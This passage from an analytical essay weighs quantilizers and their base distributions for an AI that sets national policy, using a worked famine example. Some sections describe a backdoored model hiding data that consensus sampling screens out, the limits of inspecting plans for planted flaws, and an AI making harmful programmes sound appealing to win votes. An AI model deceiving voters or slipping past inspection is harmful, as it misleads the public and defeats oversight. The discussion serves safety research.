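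If the reference is instead what would have happened without the AI, it is a guess. Nobody could check an estimate of how a country would have looked in 2070 if an AI had not started governing it in 2030.

Krakovna has considered a compromise, resetting the baseline whenever the AI completes a task, but called the idea "a bit hacky". Naiff and Goel discuss another, in which an AI chooses its actions for a whole period at once and compares the result with doing nothing from the start of that period. This would suit a ten-year programme fairly well. The AI would have a reason to end its emergency powers before the ten years were up, and no reason to flood a town built in an earlier period. But the reference point would still move every ten years, so the share of decisions open to appeal could fall to 35 per cent in a century.

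### Reasons to defer to what exists

The best-known argument for deference concerns the limits of knowledge. Edmund Burke, writing against the French Revolution in 1790, argued that old institutions contain more practical wisdom than one generation can work out for itself. In the twentieth century, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge a society depends on is scattered among millions of people, so no central planner can collect it. O'Hara (2016), in *Conservatism, Epistemology and Value*, defends a conservatism based on this kind of scepticism.

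Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, applied similar doubts to everyday administration. An official responsible for inflation could in theory rank every relevant value, list every possible policy, including abolishing all prices, and calculate which is best, but this would take an impossible amount of research. In practice the official picks a simple goal, such as stable prices, and compares a few policies close to the current one. Lindblom called this "successive limited comparisons", and political scientists now usually call it incrementalism.

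These arguments are somewhat weaker when the planner is a superintelligence, which could compare far more policies than any official. It could also use sensors and sales records to gather much of the scattered knowledge Hayek described. But Lindblom's official also had to know how much employment people would give up for stable prices, and greater intelligence does not settle that. If the AI's score gets this tradeoff wrong, the AI will find the wrong policy more reliably as it gets better at calculating.

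Incrementalism also depends on people who object to changes. Hayes, in *The Limits of Policy Change*, defends it as the product of bargaining, delay and compromise among fallible people. When a ministry cuts a subsidy by 5 per cent, farmers protest and legislators demand changes before the next cut. An AI that made equally small changes on its own would lack this process for correcting them.

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a reason for deference that does not depend on ignorance. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something better could replace them. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates this bias with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose the sculptor could make a better statue, but only by destroying *David* and reusing its unique material. On Cohen's view he should not,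 because people value that particular statue as well as the amount of beauty in it. Cohen accepted that a large enough improvement could justify the loss, but thought people should still regret it.

This argument applies however intelligent the planner is. Even if a superintelligence knew for certain that replacing a valley's old rice terraces with a food factory would feed more people, there would still be a reason to keep the terraces. But Cohen's bias protects only what has value or what people cherish, so it gives no reason to keep a cruel prison or a bad tax. The bias can also require action, since terraces collapse if nobody repairs them. The argument therefore supports protecting particular things more than it supports a base distribution centred on everything that happens to exist.

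### The reversal test

People also favour the status quo for bad reasons. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with reliable service and one with much less reliable but cheaper service. About 60 per cent of the first group and 58 per cent of the second preferred to keep the service they had. Fewer than 6 per cent of either group chose the other group's service.

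Their reversal test is a way to detect this bias. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad, we can ask whether decreasing it would be bad too. If so, they should explain why the present amount happens to be better than both slightly more and slightly less, since this is true of few points on a long scale.

Suppose the food programme keeps a grain reserve that would feed the country for three months. Officials object that four months' supply would cost too much and that two months' would be too risky. They then have to explain why three is right. Bostrom and Ord discuss several kinds of answer, and three of them fit this case:

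- Past adjustment may have found the right amount. Human hearts are probably about the right size for human bodies because evolution selected against other sizes. Officials may likewise have adjusted the reserve after each bad harvest, but this is a weaker reason if the climate has changed since.
- Changing may cost more than it gains. The United States might be better off with metric units and still be right not to switch. New granaries are also expensive, although a country pays to build them only once.
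- The change may be risky. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty includes good surprises as well as bad ones, so it favours the status quo only if the expected losses are larger.

The argument from risk is stronger for a quantilizer than for the medical enhancements that Bostrom and Ord had in mind, because a quantilizer is more likely to select programmes whose scores are too high. Any surprises from the chosen programmes will therefore tend to be bad.

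A second version, the double reversal test, takes these answers into account. Suppose a pest is about to spoil a quarter of a country's stored grain. The country expands its stock from three months' supply to four, so three remain usable. Years later the pest dies out, and the usable reserve is about to rise to four months. If nobody would want to get rid of the extra month, there is a good case for holding four months' supply today, even without a pest.

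In the original thought experiment, people use a permanent treatment to offset the brain damage from polluted water. When the chemical disappears, they are about to become more intelligent than they were before the pollution, and it would be absurd to poison the water again to prevent this. Grain is different because the government could sell the extra month's supply and spend the money on clinics. An official who would make that trade has a real reason to prefer a three-month supply, and passes the test.

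Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is an argument against putting all of the base distribution's probability on present policy. If the present level of something is not the best, a small change in one direction would help, and a distribution that covers both directions includes that change among the options to be scored. The test does not show how far the distribution should extend, and Bostrom and Ord note that it is less decisive for large changes. It also applies only to quantities that can go up or down, which excludes many questions about institutions, such as whether judges are elected. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord recognize, and that defenders of the status quo have a further way to answer it.

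### Injustice that continues by default

Institutions can last because they benefit the people who run them. *Position* (2026) argues that such institutions and a society's values sustain each other, so an AI will either reinforce the arrangement or destabilize it. Survival is weak evidence of an institution's quality, and it is no stronger for today's institutions than for past ones. A base distribution centred on present policy favours whoever benefits from that policy.

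Small changes improve a bad status quo only slowly. In 1780, Pennsylvania passed a law to abolish slavery gradually. People who were already enslaved stayed enslaved for life, and children born to enslaved mothers after the law passed had to serve until they were 28. Legislators could still describe the law as a careful step away from the status quo. If immediate abolition had been 20 steps away, the halving rule would have given it a probability of one in two million.

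Cohen's conservatism does not justify keeping an institution like slavery, because slavery has no value to preserve. The argument from ignorance is also a weak justification. People in 1780 could not predict every effect of abolition, but they knew what slavery did to the enslaved.

### The risk of carrying on

Present policy also carries a risk of catastrophe. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six. The term covers human extinction and any permanent loss of humanity's potential. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that some catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 9 per cent. For extinction, the median expert gave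 6 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent.

The table converts these estimates to ten-year risks, assuming that the risk is constant, and applies the factor of 1/q.

| Estimate | Whole period | Ten years | Bound at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe (Ord) | 17% | 1.8% | 18% |
| Catastrophe (experts) | 20% | 2.8% | 28% |
| Catastrophe (superforecasters) | 9% | 1.2% | 12% |
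| Extinction (experts) | 6% | 0.8% | 8% |
| Extinction (superforecasters) | 1% | 0.1% | 1.3% |

The estimates are judgements, and the experts and superforecasters still disagreed after months of discussion. The estimates also predate most of the recent progress in AI, which was faster than either group expected. None of them is for a world governed by a superintelligence, so they indicate the danger a status quo distribution would start with, not the further danger the AI would add.

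The true risk may be well below the bounds in the table, because much of the danger could be the same under every programme close to present policy. For example, a small change to a defence budget leaves thousands of nuclear weapons in place. Selecting among those programmes would then neither multiply that risk nor reduce it. An agreement to dismantle the weapons might reduce it a lot, but it would be many steps from present policy and have a tiny base probability.

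Caution does not always favour the status quo. If current policy has a 1.8 per cent risk of catastrophe over ten years, a reform that halves this risk but adds a new one of 0.5 per cent brings the total down to about 1.4 per cent. The new risk is hard to estimate, however, because an untried reform has no track record.

### Making the present permanent

Human institutions change partly because the people in them die, lose elections or change their minds. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that advanced AI could remove these sources of change. An institution could store its values digitally, with error correction and copies in many places. When a new question came up, it could start fresh copies of an AI with the original values and take a majority vote among them. If the institution also had unchallenged economic and military power, it could follow the same values for millions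 of years.

Forethought claims this is feasible, not that it is likely, and points out that some stability may be necessary to preserve liberal democracy. But a civilization with one government would meet several of the conditions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a global government's constitution could last for an extremely long time because no rival states would compete with it.

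Some of the values such a system preserved would probably be mistaken. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that lock-in could preserve the flaws in today's values and limit moral progress. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) raises the same concern about values that developers write into systems of government now, because those systems may outlast the moral views behind them.

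A base distribution with a fixed date could produce this result without anyone intending it. The AI would keep drawing programmes close to those of the year it started, however much people's views changed, and would treat a widely supported reform as improbable. A moving reference point lets policy follow public opinion. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* also describes a future in which the AI systems people talk to determine most of their beliefs, and policy could then follow opinions that the AI itself had shaped.

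## Combining, filtering and approving distributions

Base distributions drawn from past institutions, from imitation and from the status quo have different faults, so combining them might be safer than using any one alone. A society could average them, keep only the probability they share, or remove programmes it knows to be catastrophic. Published work on quantilizers does not seem to cover these methods, but a bound for each follows in a few lines from the bound for a single distribution.

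### Averaging the candidates

A weighted mixture gives each candidate i a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and averages the candidates' probabilities for every programme. Its expected hidden cost is the weighted average of their costs, so for a quantilizer that draws from it:

E_Q[c] ≤ (1/q) × Σ wᵢEᵢ[c]

Here Eᵢ[c] is the expected hidden cost under candidate i. Suppose the candidates give the five food programmes these probabilities, and the quotas again score highest and cause a famine.

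| Candidate | No change | Cheaper fertilizer | Roads and grain stores | Guaranteed prices | Output quotas | Chance of famine at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 20% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 100% |
| Imitation | 40% | 30% | 20% | 8% | 2% | 20% |
| Status quo | 70% | 20% | 8% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 1% |

With equal weights, the quotas make up about 4 per cent of the mixture, and the chance of famine at q = 0.1 is 40 per cent, most of it from history. Cutting history's weight to 10 per cent, with 30 per cent for imitation and 60 per cent for the status quo, lowers the chance to 17 per cent, and history still accounts for three-fifths of it. If one candidate's average harm were a thousand times that of the others, it would account for most of the mixture's average harm even at a weight of 1 per cent.

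Selection also changes how much each candidate counts. History has more high-scoring programmes than the others, so with equal weights it supplies 73 per cent of the mixture's top tenth. The AI could avoid this by first picking a candidate at random and then quantilizing within it. Each candidate would then supply a third of the draws, and the bound would be the same. In this example, the chance of famine would still be 40 per cent.

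### Keeping what the candidates share

A more cautious combination gives each programme the smallest probability that any candidate gives it. These minimums add up to a total Z, which is below 1 unless the candidates are identical. Dividing by Z makes them a distribution again. No programme can then have more than 1/Z times the probability that any one candidate gives it, and selection multiplies this by at most 1/q. So for every candidate i:

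Q(a) ≤ γᵢ(a)/(qZ)

The expected hidden cost is therefore at most the lowest candidate's cost divided by qZ. One safe candidate is enough, and nobody has to know which one it is, but the guarantee weakens as the candidates diverge. With q = 0.1, the factor is 10 when Z = 1 and 40 when Z = 0.25. The imitator that asks for help uses the same minimums but assigns the leftover probability to asking people questions.

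The distribution comes from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023), which trains two models on separate halves of a dataset so that each copyrighted work appears in only one half. In one example, each model reproduces a different memorized text half the time, and the two otherwise behave identically. The combined model never reproduces either text. With two distributions, Z equals 1 minus their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event.

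*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) extends the method to a group of models of which some number s are safe. Its rule averages the s smallest probabilities for each output, so s = 1 gives the minimum. The table applies this rule to the food programmes.

| Combination | No change | Cheaper fertilizer | Roads and grain stores | Guaranteed prices | Output quotas | Chance of famine at q = 0.1 |
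|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture | 43.3% | 26.7% | 16.0% | 10.0% | 4.0% | 40% |
| Two smallest, averaged (Z = 0.75) | 40.0% | 33.3% | 18.7% | 6.6% | 1.4% | 14% |
| Smallest (Z = 0.5) | 40.0% | 40.0% | 16.0% | 3.8% | 0.2% | 2% |

The smallest-probability rule has a better bound than the mixture only if the lowest candidate's cost is below Z times the average cost. That condition is easily met here. But if the candidates had given the quotas probabilities of 2, 3 and 4 per cent, with Z still at 0.5, the bound would have been 30 per cent for the mixture and 40 per cent for the smallest-probability rule.

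Kalai and colleagues tested their method on three sources of images, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. A plain mixture returns one of those pictures a third of the time. Their algorithm draws from the mixture, accepts a draw more readily when the sources give it similar probabilities, and abstains if it has accepted nothing after a set number of attempts. Over 30 prompts it never returned a tampered picture. It abstained on 37 per cent of prompts with one attempt and on none with four. With so few prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as 12 per cent, and the tampered source was easy to catch because it put all its probability on its own pictures.

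### What agreement leaves out

In the food example, the status quo gives the three highest-scoring programmes less probability than the other candidates do, so the smallest-probability distribution at q = 0.2 produces the same choices as the status quo alone at q = 0.1. The combination also excludes any programme to which even one candidate gives zero probability. If the historical candidate covers only what governments have already done, the combination loses every new programme that the imitator was supposed to add.

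Kalai and colleagues accept this loss because the only model to give a brilliant answer might also be the malicious one. They cite a random-number generator that the American standards agency approved as an elegant design, and that turned out years later to contain a backdoor for the National Security Agency. Their argument is persuasive where sabotage is the main danger, but weaker for a society that needs a better policy than any it has had.

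The candidates also overlap less as programmes get longer. Suppose a programme contains twenty laws, each of which can be strict or lenient. Each law is independently strict with a probability of 70 per cent under imitation and 30 per cent under the status quo. The two candidates share 60 per cent of their probability for one law, 6.5 per cent for all twenty, and less than 0.02 per cent for a hundred. At q = 0.1, the factor for twenty laws is about 150. Drawing whole programmes at once prevents selection from compounding across laws, but this combination then has little shared probability to draw from. Kalai and colleagues report the same problem with language models, whose overlap may shrink exponentially with the length of the output.

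Agreement is also weak evidence when the candidates have a common origin. Imitators learn from the historical record, and present policy is the most recent part of that record. In Virginia in 1780, all three candidates would have given high probability to programmes that relied on slavery. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) adds a way to identify models that are unsafe for a particular task and exclude them from the group decision. But it too starts from the principle that answers with more support carry less risk, and a similar rule applied to the politics of 1780 might have excluded the abolitionists.

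### Striking out known catastrophes

If people already know that output quotas cause famines, they can delete programmes that use them from the base distribution. If the deleted programmes had total probability f, rescaling multiplies the probability of each remaining programme by 1/(1 − f). The expected harm from the remaining programmes is then at most 1/(q(1 − f)) times their contribution to expected harm under the original distribution.

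In the imitation-based distribution, deleting the quotas removes a 20 per cent chance of famine and raises the base probability of guaranteed prices only from 8 to 8.2 per cent. In the history-based distribution, the quotas filled the whole top tenth at q = 0.1, and guaranteed prices fill it once the quotas are deleted. The filter raises their base probability only from 20 to 22 per cent, but it raises the chance that the quantilizer picks them from zero to 100 per cent. If guaranteed prices lead farmers to pump the groundwater dry, which nobody foresaw, the filter has made that harm certain.

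A filter can also miss programmes that closely resemble a banned one. Suppose half of the 2 per cent probability that the imitation-based distribution gives to quotas belongs to a scheme with no penalties, under which officials earn bonuses for large reported harvests. This scheme would lead to the same false reports and the same famine. A filter that bans quotas with penalties would therefore reduce the risk at q = 0.1 only from 20 per cent to about 10 per cent.

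A stronger filter would have experts, or another AI, inspect every draft. But Kalai and colleagues point to results in cryptography showing that no overseer, however intelligent, can reliably tell by examining a program whether someone has planted a vulnerability in it. A superintelligence's policy programme for a society would probably include the software that runs the ministries, so some dangers would pass any inspection.

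### Confining the guarantee to one domain

Taylor's paper also describes "targeted impact", which MIRI summarizes as the quantilizer having low impact in some restricted domain without having low impact overall. An AI that reforms agriculture is supposed to change agriculture a great deal, but people may want a guarantee that it leaves the courts and the press alone.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that Taylor's argument ends with the same condition as ordinary quantilization, so the AI seems to follow the same procedure and it is unclear where any improvement comes from. One plausible answer is that developers have less to estimate. If the hidden cost counts only harm to the courts and the press, the cost bound applies to that harm by itself, and developers need to estimate only how often programmes in the base distribution cause it. If 0.1 per cent do, the chance that the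 AI picks such a programme at q = 0.1 is at most 1 per cent.

Inside the target domain, the score is the only protection. The famine in the food example happens inside that domain, so the guarantee would not cover it. Targeted impact would suit a task whose intended effects are easy to measure, such as building a bridge. Few public programmes are like that. A food programme, for example, also changes what villagers dare to report and whom they vote for.

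### Explicit safety criteria instead of chance

SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig, designs AI systems that meet constraints, which the team calls aspirations, instead of maximizing a score. For example, a government might ask for harvests to rise by between 5 and 10 per cent. Many programmes would satisfy that, so the AI can look for a safe one among them.

Heitzig's team objects to relying on randomness for that choice because the dangerous ways of reaching a goal may not be rare enough for a random draw to avoid them. They think the AI should instead judge each plan by explicit safety criteria. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* proposes criteria that depend little on particular human values, such as how much a plan changes the environment, how novel it is, and how much power it gives the AI to change the world drastically. A quantilizer doesn't apply such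 criteria, so if guaranteed prices and grain stores score about the same, but guaranteed prices give the AI control over every farm, only γ determines which one the quantilizer is more likely to choose.

The best reply comes from the team's own experience. In one of its examples, an AI has a week to collect 14 apples and can pick at most six a day. The researchers wanted it to avoid extreme actions, so they tried a criterion that kept its target near the middle of what was still achievable. The AI picked six apples on each of the first two days. Under a second criterion, which penalized large daily harvests, it picked nothing for four days and then six on each of the last two. Neither criterion produced the moderate behaviour the researchers wanted. They concluded that any list of safety criteria may be incomplete, which would make it another faulty score, and that the AI should keep a good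 deal of randomness in its choice. The introductory post lists the level of randomization among the safety criteria.

The objection is strongest against a uniform base distribution, where all the protection comes from chance. With an informed distribution, most of the protection comes from the probabilities it assigns. Explicit criteria could improve those probabilities, for example by halving the weight of any programme that gives the AI new powers. The limit of 1/q would still apply if the criteria were wrong.

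### Who sets the distribution

In the food example, the same three candidates give a chance of famine anywhere from 2 to 40 per cent, depending on how people combine them, so whoever chooses the method largely determines that figure. A faction that wants quotas would press for a mixture with a heavy weight on history, while one that wants nothing to change would press for the smallest-probability rule and add a candidate full of zeros. Kalai and colleagues note that one hostile model can force their method to abstain when s = 1. Similarly, a single deputy could end a session of the Polish parliament in the eighteenth century, and many sessions passed no laws.

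Everyone in the society bears the risk, including people who never agreed to it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI but would share the danger from a superintelligence. They infer that she should also share the benefits. It seems just as fair for people like her to have a say in q, since q limits how far the AI can multiply the danger.

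One way to give everyone a say is to ask each voter for a value of q and use the median. If every voter has a favourite value and likes other values less the further they are from it, nobody gains by exaggerating. But voters would need some idea of what q does, and they might be as tempted as a government to set it too low.

### Laws drawn by lot

Governments already use chance to choose people, a practice political theorists call sortition. Ancient Athens filled its council of 500 by lot, and several modern countries have chosen citizens' assemblies the same way. There is much less precedent for choosing laws by lot, although chance sometimes comes close to doing so. In January 2018, after a tied election in Virginia, an official drew a name from a bowl, and the draw settled which party controlled the state's House of Delegates.

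The philosopher John Broome argued in 1990 that a lottery is fair when several people have equal claims to something they cannot share. If two villages need a grain store equally and the state can build only one this year, a draw respects both claims by giving each village an equal chance. His argument does little to justify choosing a national programme at random, because the people affected rarely have equal claims. Those who would starve under the quotas have a much stronger claim than those who would earn a little more.

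The political theorist Peter Stone offers a defence that fits quantilizers better. Stone argues that a lottery keeps reasons out of a decision, which is useful when people have grounds to fear bad reasons. A random draw from the top tenth stops a lobby, or a flaw in the score, from determining the final choice. But the draw also excludes good reasons, so a minister could explain why the programme was among the best tenth but not why it was chosen over the others in that group. With sortition, people chosen by lot can still debate and give reasons for their decisions.

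Ronald Dworkin, a philosopher of law, criticized "checkerboard" laws that treat similar people differently for no reason of principle, such as a ban on abortion that applies only to women born in even years. A quantilizer that made a separate draw for each citizen would produce laws of this kind. One draw for the whole country treats everyone alike while the programme lasts, but a new draw ten years later could still change the sentence for the same crime by chance.

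People may also want some things kept out of the lottery. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that most people would much prefer guaranteed power over their own life to a 10 per cent chance of power over ten lives. The expected number of lives is the same, but the gamble usually leaves a person with no control. That is a reason to remove, before the draw, any programme that takes away basic rights, even if a few such programmes would have worked out well.

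### Approval by voters or a legislature

A vote on the chosen programme would give it some of the authority that a draw lacks. British Columbia has combined a draw with a vote. In 2004, 160 randomly chosen residents designed a new voting system for the province. In a referendum the next year, 57.7 per cent voted for it, just short of the 60 per cent the government had required, so the old system stayed.

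How far a programme's probability can rise above its base probability depends on what happens after voters reject a draw. If the AI keeps drawing until voters approve something, and they approve a share A of its draws, a programme's final probability can be up to 1/(qA) times its base probability. With q = 0.1 and an approval rate of 10 per cent, that is a hundredfold increase. If the AI gets at most n draws, the increase is also at most n/q. If it gets only one draw and present policy continues after a "no", the factor stays at 1/q and a vote can only reduce the harm from new programmes, although a "no" leaves the society with whatever harm present policy does. The same arithmetic applies if officials quietly repeat the draw until they like the result, so the draw has to take place in public.

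Legislators usually want to amend a bill instead of just accepting or rejecting it. Amendments could remove dangers that the AI's score missed. But the amended programme is no longer a draw from the base distribution, so the cost bound does not cover it, and its safety depends on the legislators' judgement.

Voters judge a programme by what they hear about it, and a superintelligence could make a bad one sound good. Suppose 5 per cent of drafts have misleading descriptions, and voters approve 90 per cent of those but only 30 per cent of the honest ones. About 14 per cent of approved programmes would then have misleading descriptions. If the AI also ranked its drafts by how likely voters were to approve them and put only the top 5 per cent on the ballot, all of those would have misleading descriptions, and voters would approve 90 per cent of them.

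Leaving predicted approval out of the score would avoid the worst of this. An independent office could write the description that voters see, as officials already do for some referendums, but the office would have to understand a programme that a superintelligence wrote. A second vote two years into the programme would let people judge results instead of promises. Voters would notice a famine by then, but they might not yet notice that the groundwater is running out.
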